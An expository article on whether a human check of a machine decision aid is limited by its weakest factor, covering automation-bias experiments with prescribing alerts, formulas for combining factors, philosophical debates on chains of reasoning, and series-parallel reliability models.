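# Weakest-link models of human-machine verification and reliability

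## The claim that the weakest factor limits verification

A decision aid is a machine that recommends, alerts or ranks while a person makes the final decision. Hospitals use such aids to flag dangerous prescriptions, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and public authorities to sort claims for benefits. All of these aids sometimes err, and the usual safeguard is the person, who is expected to notice the errors. Weakest-link models are meant to describe how good that safeguard can be. A human check depends on several factors, including the machine's design, the person's skill and the time available. The stronger claim in these models is that the worst factor determines the result, however good the others are.

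### Checking a prescribing alert

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) illustrate such a check in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe lists of medicines for invented patients, using a simulated hospital system. Every list contained one medicine that the patient should not have received. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. In some scenarios the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In others it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. In the rest the alerts were off. The students could always consult a standard drug reference within the system, and the researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double check.

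Opening that reference and comparing it with the alert is verification, meaning the steps a person takes to check whether a machine's output is correct. A student who skips those steps or does them badly can make an omission error, which is missing a problem because the decision aid did not flag it, or a commission error, which is acting on the aid's wrong advice. With faulty alerts, the students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of scenarios and withheld the safe one in 64.3%. Without alerts, the figures were 49.1% and 7.4%. The faulty alerts therefore made both outcomes more common. But students missed about half of the planted errors even without alerts, so only the excess of roughly 29 percentage points in missed errors is due to the aid.

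That excess comes from what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Lyell and colleagues take their definition from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who described the cue as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

The system also logged who opened the reference and for how long. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed this log, excluding the scenarios in which the experimenters had interrupted the students. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when faulty alerts were on than when there were none, and those who did not look it up missed the error more often. But looking up a medicine was often not enough. Of the students who opened the entry for the falsely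 flagged medicine, which contradicted the alert, 45.9% obeyed the alert anyway. Students who made omission errors had spent 24.7% of their task time in the reference, against 28.4% for those who did not, and Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera concluded that the adequacy of verification is a matter of degree. The difference in reading time is modest, though, and the experimenters did not assign reading times, so it may partly reflect that careful students both read longer and make fewer errors.

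*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the subject, distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the cue without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach, while in the strong form the person is aware of that evidence and follows the cue anyway. In the log, students who never opened the reference showed the weak form. Those who opened it and still followed the alert are harder to classify, because they may not have taken in what it said.

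"Verifiability" here means how well a given person, in given conditions, can check a given system's output. The same software can therefore be easy to check for a pharmacist with a free hour and nearly impossible for a new doctor on a night shift. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, likewise place it on a spectrum that depends on the person, the task and whatever explanation the machine supplies. Their example is a machine that reports whether a maze has a way through. A person given only a "yes" has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if the machine also draws the path, the person can trace it in moments. Tracing a valid path confirms the "yes", but finding that the path runs through a wall doesn't refute it, because the maze may still have another way through.

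### The proposal

Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Addressing Automation Bias through Verifiability*, make a structural claim about this dependence. Ruschemeier is a legal scholar at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Germany, and Hondrich worked on her research project about automation bias as a legal problem. They worry that the law regulates decision aids lightly because it assumes the person making the final decision will catch the errors. The paper ends with suggestions for legislators, but it mainly sorts everything that affects verification into three factors.

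The system factor is verification complexity, a term from an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera. It is the number of steps a check requires to acquire, transform, interpret and use information. The user factor, verification propensity, covers lasting traits, such as a person's confidence in their own ability to scrutinise decisions, and passing states, such as tiredness. The context factor covers time constraints and cognitive load, the mental effort that the work demands.

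In the prescribing experiment, the system factor was favourable because the alert linked to the drug reference, and the researchers had made sure that the reference contained what a student needed to identify the error. The context was also favourable, at least in the scenarios behind the log analysis, which had no time limit or competing duties. The users were beginners, and 55.8% of them rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. Someone applying a weakest-link model would point to the user factor as the limit on verification. That is a guess, because nobody scored the three factors, and a student may misread a drug entry out of ignorance, boredom or trust.

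The factors are also less distinct than the list suggests. Cognitive load appears under context, but Hondrich and Ruschemeier report that better interfaces reduce it, and an interface is part of the system. Descriptions of the user factor also vary. "Propensity" suggests willingness, but their main claim refers to the user's capacity, and the project's poster, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem* (2023), lists the user's ability to verify. An experienced pharmacist may be able to verify an output but unwilling to do so, while a diligent first-year student may have the willingness without the ability. If the two are separate, there are four factors, and which one is lowest may change.

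The main claim is that the factors are non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. A course mark that averages an essay and an exam is compensatory, since a good essay can offset a poor exam. By contrast, a group of walkers who have to stay together moves at the pace of the slowest, however fast the others are. Hondrich and Ruschemeier claim that verification is limited in the same way. The system must be verifiable, the user must have the capacity to verify and the context must be favourable, and the lowest of the three "would limit the overall verifiability". The strictest form of this claim is the weakest-link rule, under which the whole equals its lowest factor. The factor that is lowest in a particular case is the limiting factor.

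Whether this is true affects which improvements are worth paying for. Suppose a benefits office buys a more transparent system for caseworkers who have two minutes per file. If the factors compensate for one another, the new system improves the check somewhat. If the weakest-link rule holds and time is the limiting factor, the system doesn't improve the check at all, and the office should have spent the money on staff.

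Hondrich and Ruschemeier offer thin support for this claim. They point to studies in which changing a single system, user or context factor significantly affected automation bias. These effects show that each factor matters, but not that the others cannot make up for it. They also suggest that critics of explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people, may be arguing in a similar direction. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for judges. The judges did not know that its more than 130 inputs left out the severity of the crime, so they probably did not consider this critical fact in their own assessment. This is a good example of a system's output failing because its user lacked a piece of knowledge, but it does not show that nothing else could have helped. A judge with more time, or with a habit of asking what a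 score leaves out, might have found the gap.

Hondrich and Ruschemeier contributed their short paper to the second European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, in Winterthur in June 2023. It contains no formal model or new data, and they word the claim cautiously, writing that earlier studies "suggest" it. They also describe interactions, in which the effect of changing one factor depends on the level of another, and these may or may not be compatible with a minimum. On the poster, where they had less room for qualifications, they simply call the factors "nicht-kompensatorisch" (non-compensatory). The paper's cautious version is the one to take seriously, as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

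### The pair and the check

Hondrich and Ruschemeier claim that the human check within a human-machine pair is only as good as its weakest factor. The phrase "weakest link" can easily lead readers to mistake this for the claim that the pair is only as reliable as its worse member. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Fok and Weld have an example that shows this, although they built it for another purpose (to criticise a popular definition of appropriate reliance on AI). Two people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The machine that advises them is terrible, with an accuracy of 10%, but it explains itself so well that both can tell perfectly whether it is right. Each accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise solves the problem unaided. The joint reliability, meaning the share of cases in which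 human and machine together end with the right result, is then

Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

In both lines, the first term is the share of images the machine gets right, and the second is the share it gets wrong multiplied by the person's own accuracy. The sum assumes that Avery and Blake are as accurate on the images the machine gets wrong as on the others. The machine is the worse member of each pair, at 10%, and both pairs are far more accurate than the machine and slightly more accurate than their better member. These counterexamples show that "only as reliable as the worse member" is false as a general law about pairs.

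The example does not test the claim that the weakest factor limits verification. Fok and Weld stipulate that Avery and Blake both verify perfectly, so every factor that verification depends on must be adequate. The pairs still end up 27 points apart because spotting a wrong answer is different from finding the right one. Without the ability to verify, the outcome depends on what the person does instead. Avery's pair drops to 10% if Avery accepts everything the machine says, but stays at 80% if Avery ignores it.

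A pair can also be reliable without any verification. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a person approves every output unread, their joint reliability is 99%. So a study that reports only how often pairs reach the right answer cannot establish how good the verification was or which factor limited it.

### What "limited by" can mean

Even when applied only to the check, the claim that "the lowest factor limits the whole" has more than one meaning. Suppose someone could score each factor from 0 to 1, and in one office the system gets 0.9, the user 0.8 and the context 0.4.

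On the strictest reading, verifiability equals its lowest factor. In this office, context is the lowest factor at 0.4, so verifiability is also 0.4. Improving the system to 1.0 changes nothing, but improving the context to 0.6 raises verifiability to 0.6. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, because a single clear case in which strengthening a factor other than the weakest improved verification would disprove it.

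A weaker reading treats the lowest factor as a ceiling on the whole. Verifiability is then at most 0.4, but it could be 0.3 if the imperfect system and the imperfect user each reduce it. A better system might raise it from 0.3 to 0.35. That would be partial compensation below the ceiling, so the benefits office from earlier would get some benefit from the money it spent.

The claim could also mean that each factor has a minimum, say 0.5, and that the check is inadequate whenever any factor falls below it. The office fails because of its context, and improving the software won't change that. Once every factor meets its minimum, this reading sets no further limit, and a very good system might well make up for a middling user. A practical advantage of minimums is that a rule can set them in different units, such as minutes per case for time and a qualification for skill. The other two readings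 need a common scale, because finding the lowest factor requires judging whether a tired user is worse than a check with nine steps.

Hondrich and Ruschemeier's wording fits more than one of these readings. They call verifiability a "minimum necessary requirement" for meaningful human involvement and say that a sufficiently verifiable arrangement needs all three factors in place, which suggests a floor for each factor. Their sentence about the lowest factor limiting the whole suggests a ceiling or equality. Read strictly, the label "non-compensatory" fits only equality, because floors and ceilings both leave some room for one factor to compensate for another. The floor reading is probably the most charitable, because they are seeking a legal standard.

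The claim also has a precedent in the psychology of groups. Fok and Weld recount the work of Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who in 1980 listed four conditions for one member of a group to show the others that an answer is correct. The group must share a verbal or mathematical system, and there must be enough information for a solution within it. The members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution. The member who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Because all four must hold, the list looks like a set of minimum requirements, though the last one falls on the party giving the answer (in a human-machine pair, the machine) rather than the one checking it. But Laughlin and Adamopoulos also arranged tasks along a continuum, from puzzles with a provable answer to matters of taste. If demonstrability comes in degrees, a list of necessary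 conditions does not determine how the degrees combine.

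## Combining factors by sum, by product and by minimum

Suppose again that someone has scored the three factors of verification from 0 to 1, with s for the system, u for the user and c for the context, and wants to combine them into a single number V for verifiability. The formula for V determines how far a good score on one factor can make up for a bad score on another, so the claim that the factors are non-compensatory is a claim about which formula is right.

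### Three formulas

The weighted sum gives every factor a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

V = w₁s + w₂u + w₃c

With equal weights, V is the ordinary average. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1 × w₁ to V whatever the other scores are, so a better system helps an office with no time to check as much as one with plenty of time. The weighted sum is the standard example of a compensatory rule, because a gain in skill offsets a loss of time at a fixed rate.

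The product multiplies the scores:

V = s × u × c

When V is the product s × u × c, raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1 × u × c to V. That is 0.081 if u and c are both 0.9, but only 0.018 if u is 0.9 and c is 0.2. The factors therefore interact, and a single score of zero makes V zero. In economists' O-ring model of production, which has the same form, one botched task can ruin the finished item. But scores above zero can still compensate for one another. If c falls by a tenth of its value, raising u by a ninth of its value restores V exactly.

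The minimum is the weakest-link rule:

V = min(s, u, c)

When V is the minimum of the scores, raising the lowest score raises V by the same amount until that score reaches the second-lowest. Raising any other score doesn't change V.

Two invented offices show how far the rules diverge. Office A has good software and good staff but little time for each file, and scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). Office B is middling on all three factors and scores (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). Office A then gets more time for each file, which raises its context score from 0.3 to 0.5.

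| Rule | Office A | Office B | Office A with more time | Gain from the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.067 |
| Product | 0.243 | 0.343 | 0.405 | 0.162 |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

Both offices have the same average. Office B initially scores higher under both the product and the minimum. With the extra time, Office A overtakes Office B under the product but still trails it under the minimum.

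The absolute gains in the last column are a little misleading, because products of fractions tend to be small. Relative to its starting value, Office A's result rises by about 10% under the average and by two thirds under both the product and the minimum. The last two match because multiplying the lowest score by some number multiplies the product by that number, and the minimum too, as long as the score remains the lowest. So improving the worst factor is a poor way to find out which of these two rules holds. The rules give different results when someone improves a factor that is not the worst. If Office A raises its software score from 0.9 to 1.0 instead of adding time, the average rises by 0.033, the product by 0.027 and the minimum not at all.

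The weakest-link rule is less plausible for Office B. Its three scores are equal, so under the rule, raising only one has no effect, however large the increase. Doubling the time per file from five minutes to ten, for example, would not help unless the software and the staff also improved. In a real office, though, a middling caseworker with middling software would presumably catch at least a few more errors with the extra time.

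### Degrees of compensation

The product is awkward to compare with the other rules because three scores of 0.7 give 0.343. Taking the cube root fixes this and gives the geometric mean, which is 0.7 for Office B and 0.624 for Office A. The geometric mean belongs to a family of formulas called power means:

M(p) = [(sᵖ + uᵖ + cᵖ) / 3]^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. A negative p turns small scores into large numbers, which dominate the average. For Office A and p = −1, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 become 1.11, 1.11 and 3.33. Their average is 1.85, so the combined score is 1/1.85 = 0.54. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum.

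| p | Name | Office A | Skill needed to offset one unit of lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.700 | 1 |
| near 0 | Geometric mean | 0.624 | 3 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.540 | 9 |
| −5 | (none) | 0.373 | 729 |
| minus infinity | Minimum | 0.300 | No amount is enough |

Office B scores 0.7 on every line. The last column gives the exchange rate between skill and time for very small changes. It equals (u/c) to the power 1 − p, and in Office A u is three times c. Under the average, one unit of skill replaces one unit of time. At p = −5, replacing one unit of time takes 729 units of skill, so skill can barely compensate for a lack of time.

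Strictly speaking, only the last line of the table is non-compensatory. But the family also allows a looser claim, that strength in one factor makes up for very little weakness in another. That may be all a designer needs, and it is about as much as an experiment could support. At p = −10, Office A scores 0.335, which no realistic study of human checking would distinguish from 0.3.

### Which formulas fit "limited by"

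The claim that the lowest factor limits the whole could mean that the whole equals the lowest factor, that it cannot exceed the lowest factor, or that each factor must reach some minimum level. The office in the earlier example scored 0.9 for the system, 0.8 for the user and 0.4 for the context. These scores have an average of 0.7, a product of 0.288 and a minimum of 0.4.

Only the minimum fits the reading that the result equals the weakest factor. The minimum and the product both fit the reading that the weakest factor is a ceiling, because multiplying 0.4 by numbers no greater than 1 cannot make it larger. Perfecting the system raises the product from 0.288 to 0.32, a real gain that stays below the ceiling of 0.4. The average can easily exceed that ceiling.

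However, the geometric mean of the same office's factors is 0.66, well above the lowest factor, even though the geometric mean is the cube root of the product and so always ranks offices in the same order. Whether the lowest factor is a ceiling therefore depends on what the number V stands for. If V only ranks offices from more to less verifiable, the idea of a ceiling does not apply.

None of the formulas includes a threshold that every factor must reach. Suppose that threshold is 0.5. An office at (1.0, 1.0, 0.4) fails and Office B passes, but the failing office has the higher product, 0.4 against 0.343. The average does worse, because it gives 0.6 to an office with excellent software, excellent staff and no time to check anything, at (0.9, 0.9, 0). That is a good reason to reject the plain average, at least near the bottom of the scale, but not a reason to prefer the minimum to the product,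 because both give that office zero.

All three formulas also assume, perhaps wrongly, that improving one factor never makes verification worse. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite studies in which explanations, which should make a system easier to check, worsened automation bias because users came to trust the system more than it deserved. A defender of the formulas can reply that the explanations raised s and lowered u at the same time. This keeps the arithmetic intact, but if changing the system also changes the user, nobody can raise one factor alone, and the formulas no longer predict the effect of buying better software.

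### The problem of a common scale

The choice of scale can decide which factor scores lowest. Suppose an office has a system at 0.6, staff at 0.6 and five minutes per file. An assessor who gives full marks for ten minutes scores the context at 0.5 and finds that time is the limiting factor. Another assessor, who gives full marks for six minutes, scores the context at 0.83 and finds that the system and the staff tie for lowest. The first assessor recommends hiring more people, and the second recommends training and new software.

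A change of unit affects the product and the weighted sum less than it affects the minimum. Under the product, the office scores 0.18 with the first assessor and 0.30 with the second, but the change multiplies every other office's product by the same amount (unless an office hits the maximum of 1), so the order of the offices doesn't change. Under the weighted sum, a change of unit is equivalent to a change of weight, and the assessor has to choose weights anyway. The minimum requires all the factors to be on one scale, because otherwise "lowest" has no meaning.

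Once the factors can be compared on a common scale, taking the minimum requires little else. Squaring all the scores, or transforming them all in another way that preserves their order, changes the numbers but not which of them is lowest. The only difficulty is comparing one factor with another, and Hondrich and Ruschemeier propose no way of doing this.

Time, skill and software could be scored on a common scale using the detection rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the human check finds and corrects. Each factor's score is the detection rate that people reach when that factor is as it is in the office and the other two are as good as they can be. For example, if the office allows two minutes per file, and expert staff with the best available software catch 40% of errors in that time, then time scores 0.4.

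But on this scale the ceiling reading is true almost by definition. The real office's software and staff are no better than the ideal ones, so its detection rate cannot exceed 0.4, provided that improvements never lower it. The same reasoning applies to each factor, so V cannot exceed the lowest score. An experiment that confirmed the ceiling would show only that better software and staff do no harm. The weakest-link rule is interesting mainly because the equality reading still makes a substantial prediction, namely that once time has limited the detection rate to 0.4, mediocre staff and software do not lower it further.

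### Cut-offs in place of scores

Decision researchers have long had a rule that does not need a common scale. Jedidi and Kohli (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, trace it to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who in 1951 described "conjunctive behavior", in which "several attributes are required, each to a minimum degree". For example, a person following a conjunctive rule might want a flat with at least two bedrooms, under a certain rent, and within half an hour of work. They would reject a flat an hour away even if it had a third bedroom. Coombs contrasted this with disjunctive behaviour, in which one good attribute is enough.

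Each cut-off keeps its own unit, as the floors for verification do. In *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, MacCrimmon (1968) grouped decision methods by how many of the attributes' dimensions they keep. His examples included weapon systems, which differ in vulnerability, reliability, cost and yield. He placed maximin, which judges each option by its worst attribute, with additive weighting among the methods that work in a single dimension. He placed satisficing, which accepts any option that is good enough on every attribute, among the methods that keep all the dimensions. In this respect the minimum is closer to the weighted sum than to the cut-offs that people often confuse it with.

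Cut-offs also have some empirical support. Hillel Einhorn (1970) approximated the conjunctive and disjunctive rules with nonlinear functions, which fitted certain decision data better than a linear model did. According to Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, Einhorn showed that a conjunctive strategy is more appropriate when accepting a bad option does a lot of damage. This applies fairly directly to human checks. Wrongly certifying that a caseworker can catch a machine's errors may do much more harm than wrongly demanding more staff, and the greater that difference, the stronger the case for cut-offs.

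Jedidi and Kohli loosened the conjunctive rule, which requires all m attributes to be acceptable, in two ways. First, they let a consumer require only that at least t attributes be acceptable. The rule is conjunctive when t = m and disjunctive when t = 1, and values in between allow some compensation. Second, they let the consumer be unsure whether a given attribute level is acceptable, and assigned a probability that it is.

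Suppose that workloads and staffing in the two offices vary from day to day, and that each score is the chance that a factor meets its cut-off on a given day. If the chances are independent, all three factors meet their cut-offs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 in Office A and 0.343 in Office B, the same as the products calculated earlier. A strict rule with uncertain cut-offs is therefore, on average, a product. If two out of three factors are enough, the probabilities are 0.864 for Office A and 0.784 for Office B, so Office A now ranks higher. The choice between a product and cut-offs therefore depends partly on whether one is describing a single file on a single day or the long run.

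The rule avoids a common scale, but it yields only a pass or a fail. It gives no reason to improve an office that has barely passed, and no credit to one that has nearly passed. Cut-offs that vary by user can also reintroduce the compensation that the rule was meant to exclude. How many minutes a check needs depends on how many steps the system requires and how quickly the person reads. If the cut-off for time is lower for a pharmacist than for a student, the pharmacist's skill is making up for less time. A fixed cut-off avoids this, but it will be too strict for some pairs of user and system and too lax for others.

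Jedidi and Kohli found that their models predicted about as well as linear ones in their applications, which included 175 shoppers' verdicts on 32 hypothetical batteries. They warn that a linear model can fit such data well and still lead to different recommendations, so a good fit for a sum is weak evidence that people are adding.

### Chains and cables

Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether support for a conclusion behaves like a sum, a product or a minimum. In his 1785 essay *Of Reasoning*, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote that in a chain of reasoning the evidence of the conclusion "can be no greater than that of the weakest link of the chain". By "evidence" he meant how evident a claim is, and Jonathan Bennett's modernised text, *Reasoning* (2006), uses "evidentness" instead. Reid's claim sets only an upper limit, so the conclusion could still be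 less evident than the weakest link.

Reid held that once a mathematical claim has one sound proof, further proofs add nothing. Reasoning about matters of fact, he thought, usually depends on many arguments that point to the same conclusion, none of them sufficient alone. His example was the existence of Oliver Cromwell, and he compared the arguments to a rope of "many slender filaments twisted together", which can bear a load that no single filament could.

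Charles Peirce used the same pair of images against Descartes in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), accusing him of hanging philosophy on a single thread of inference. He argued that philosophers should imitate the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of their arguments. Their reasoning should be a cable, whose fibres may be very thin as long as they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected". He did not explain what he meant by "connected". Presumably the arguments should bear on the same conclusion but not all depend on the same doubtful premise, since they would all fail if it were false. Reid was clearer. He thought the agreement of many witnesses could equal a demonstration, but only if they had no chance to agree on a story beforehand.

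Much later, Pollock (2001) defended the equality reading in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*. He set out rules for drawing conclusions that the reasoner must be ready to withdraw, and built them into OSCAR, his design for an artificial agent. Under his weakest-link principle, if an argument has no counterarguments, its conclusion's degree of justification equals the lowest among its premises and the reasons it uses.

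The obvious alternative to Pollock's principle is to multiply probabilities. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, while Pollock's principle gives 0.9. Pollock replied that a hundred independent premises at 0.99 have a joint probability of only 0.37, so on the probabilistic view nobody could be justified in relying on all of them together. Yet an engineer building a bridge will readily use a hundred independent measurements to compute the size of a girder. He concluded that deduction from justified premises yields justified conclusions, so the number of premises cannot reduce the support. He then extended the principle to uncertain inferences by rewriting each one as a conditional statement ("if P, then Q") and adding it to the premises of a deductive argument.

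The girder example is not very convincing, because the engineer doesn't need all hundred measurements to be exactly right. Small errors partly cancel, and a safety margin covers most of what remains. If a single wrong measurement could bring down the bridge, the engineer would be right to worry about the 0.37.

One of Pollock's own lottery examples shows how far the minimum can be from the probability that a whole argument holds. Ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and nine other tickets have a chance of about 11% each. Someone could argue that tickets 2 through 10 will each lose, and that ticket 1 must therefore win. Each link in this argument has a probability of about 0.89, so the weakest link does too, but the probability that all nine links hold is one in a million. Pollock doesn't accept the conclusion, because the opposing argument is stronger and he subtracts the weaker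 strength from the greater one, but the minimum still gives the bad argument a fairly high score before the subtraction.

Subtracting strengths requires a common scale, which Hondrich and Ruschemeier lack and Pollock builds. He matches any reason with a statistical argument for the opposite conclusion, of the form "a proportion r of such things are so, and this is such a thing", and finds the r at which the two cancel. The strength of the reason is log(r/(1 − r)), which is zero when r is 1/2 and infinite when r is 1. He admits that he has no prior argument for this function and chose it because it gives plausible answers in cases like the lottery.

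Most of the difference between 0.9 and 0.59 comes from how much the five steps' failures overlap. Each step fails in 10% of cases. If all the failures fall in the same cases, all five steps hold in the remaining 90%, which matches the minimum. If no two steps ever fail in the same case, all five hold in only 50%. If the failures are independent, all five hold in 59%. So although the term "weakest link" suggests a cautious estimate, the minimum is the most optimistic one possible for a sequence of necessary steps with known success rates.

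A human check's detection rate is a frequency, so it must obey these limits. Pollock could reply that justification is not a frequency and need not obey them, but that reply is worth considering only for beliefs. Suppose a check requires the caseworker to have enough time, to be paying attention and to know the rules, and each condition holds for some share of the files. The weakest-link rule, which takes the smallest share, is then correct only if the failures are nested, for instance if attention lapses only on files that the caseworker was rushing anyway. If the conditions fail independently, the correct rate is the product of the three shares.

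### Whether a human check is a link or a fibre

When a person approves a machine's output, the approval becomes part of the case for acting on it. It could be another link in a chain, which can only weaken the case, or another fibre in a cable, which can strengthen it. Reid had this argument with David Hume. Hume claimed that whenever people judge something, they should also judge the reliability of that judgement, then the reliability of the second judgement, and so on. He argued that because each review is uncertain, each reduces confidence until no belief remains. If every review preserved 90% of the confidence before it, five reviews would leave 59% of the original and fifty would leave about 0.5%.

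Reid answered that Hume had the effect of a review backwards. Someone who re-examines a proof and finds nothing wrong with it should be more confident than before. He compared the first judgement to the testimony of a credible witness and the review to an inquiry into the witness's character. If the inquiry turns up nothing bad, it "must confirm, and not weaken, his testimony". The review then adds support, as a fibre adds strength to a rope. Reid added that someone who discovers that the first judgement was hasty, heated or self-interested should examine the evidence again, slowly and coolly, which may confirm the judgement or overturn it. Haste, heat and self-interest resemble user and context factors, and Reid's remedy is to improve these conditions and then check again.

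Reid seems right about this, but his argument depends on the reviewer looking at the evidence. He distinguished direct evidence from mere presumption. Knowing that a judge was biased, for example, does not prove the verdict wrong. Similarly, knowing that a machine is usually right gives only a presumption that its latest output is right. A student who reads the entry in the drug reference has direct evidence, but one who approves the prescription because the software raised no alert has only the presumption that the software already supplied, so the approval adds no evidence. Reid accused Hume of counting one uncertainty twice, which he compared to taking "credit twice in an account for the same article". An organisation that treats approval without review as a second opinion similarly counts one reason for confidence twice.

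Pollock's account of testimony supports a similar conclusion. He denied that separate reasons for a belief add up, and held that two undefeated arguments justify a conclusion only as well as the stronger of them. If Brown and Smith both report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, Pollock pointed out, whether two reports are better than one depends on the speakers. Agreement makes the report more probable if people make their assertions independently, but less probable in a community whose members confirm each other's statements only when they are lying. Because the combined strength of two sources depends on how they are related, no formula can calculate it from their separate strengths alone, whether the sources are Brown and Smith or a machine and its reviewer.

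Some checks fit neither image. A person who has traced the machine's path through the maze has a proof, so the machine's reliability no longer matters. In other cases, a reviewer can reject a correct output, so a right result requires both that the machine is right and that the person lets its answer through. The person is then a link after all, in what engineers call a series arrangement.

The human check is often one fibre in a bundle, but it is itself a chain of steps. The student has to open the right entry, understand it and act on it. In the prescribing experiment, 54.1% of the students who opened the entry contradicting a false alert went on to disregard the alert. If 80% of a class opened the entry, the check would succeed for 0.8 × 0.541, or about 43%, of the class. This multiplication doesn't assume independence, because the 54.1% already covers only students who opened the entry.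 However, s, u and c are not steps, and a single factor can affect several steps. A shortage of time, for example, can stop a student from opening the entry and also from understanding it. Whether the factors multiply as the steps do is an empirical question.

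## How a human check changes the reliability of a machine

A check with several steps is usually less reliable than its least reliable step, but adding such a check to a machine can still remove about half of the machine's errors. Two standard formulas for systems with several parts explain both facts and, with one addition, also show when a check makes the results worse.

### Series and parallel arrangements

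A series arrangement works only if every part works, and a parallel arrangement works if at least one part does. Let r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ be the reliabilities of the parts, meaning the probability that each one works. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a rule for each arrangement in its online statistics handbook. For parts in series, multiply the reliabilities:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

For parts in parallel, multiply the failure rates:

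1 − R = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Both rules assume that the parts fail independently, meaning that one part's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Two such parts with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have a joint reliability of 0.72 in series. In parallel, their joint reliability is 0.98, because both fail in 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of cases.

A series system fails whenever any of its parts fails, so it is at most as reliable as its worst part. A parallel system needs only one working part, which makes it at least as reliable as its best part. Both limits hold even if the failures are not independent.

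Engineers did not always realise that a series system could be less reliable than its least reliable part. According to *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977), they used to think of complex electronic equipment as a chain, and saw little sense in making some links much stronger than others. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the product rule to wartime Germany, where the first ten V-1 missiles all failed although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant on the project, worked out that the reliabilities of the parts multiply, so a missile with very many reliable parts can still be unreliable. A textbook passage on the website Technocrazed adds that the engineers had first taken the system's reliability to be that of its weakest component, and then the average of all the components. That account is secondhand and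 suspiciously neat, but it describes people trying both the minimum and the average on real hardware and finding them too optimistic.

The image of the chain is still partly right. As NIST notes, a series system fails when its first part fails, so it lasts only as long as its shortest-lived part. In a missile that fails, one part fails first and ends the flight. But that part may be a valve in one missile and a gyroscope in another, so the share of missiles that succeed depends on all the parts. Human checks may be similar. Even if each missed error has only one cause, that cause may be lack of time in one case and lack of knowledge in another.

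### The stages inside a check

To correct a machine's error, a person has to decide to look, have the evidence, recognise the error and act on it. These stages form a series, because the error survives if any of them fails. Suppose that the person looks into 80% of the machine's errors, has the evidence for 90% of those, recognises 70% of the errors for which the evidence is there, and acts on 95% of the errors recognised. The detection rate is then

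0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.48

Of 1,000 machine errors, the person looks into 800, has the evidence for 720, recognises 504 and corrects about 479. The check corrects fewer than half of the errors, even though its weakest stage, recognition, succeeds 70% of the time.

As with the students who opened the drug reference, this multiplication does not assume independence, though it would if an organisation measured the stages separately. For example, the organisation might test recognition by telling staff to look at every case and giving them all the evidence. The 70% from that test might not apply to the cases that staff choose to look into in their normal work.

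In the staged model, raising the probability that the person looks from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the detection rate from 0.48 to 0.54. If these stages were the factors in the weakest-link rule, the same change would have no effect, because recognition is the weakest stage. The staged model therefore contradicts the equality reading of "limited by", in which the detection rate equals the weakest factor, but fits the ceiling reading, in which the rate cannot exceed that factor.

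The calculation assumes that a person who rejects a wrong output replaces it with the right one, so the detection rate counts only errors that the person also corrects. Correction is automatic when there are only two possible answers, but in other tasks the person must also find the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a model's two leading candidate answers. On a set of 122 low-confidence questions, they adopted the model's suggestion 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

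Nuclear safety analysts already use a staged model of human action, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS-ECA, to estimate how often operators will fail at a task. The method divides an action into critical tasks, and each critical task into as many as five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. A critical task fails if any function it needs fails, and the action fails if any critical task fails. Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra explain in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* that the method takes the "probabilistic sum" of the failure probabilities, which is one minus the product of the success probabilities. This is the series formula.

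Time has its own term in the method. If Pc is the probability that one of the mental functions fails, and Pt the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, then the overall probability of error is

1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

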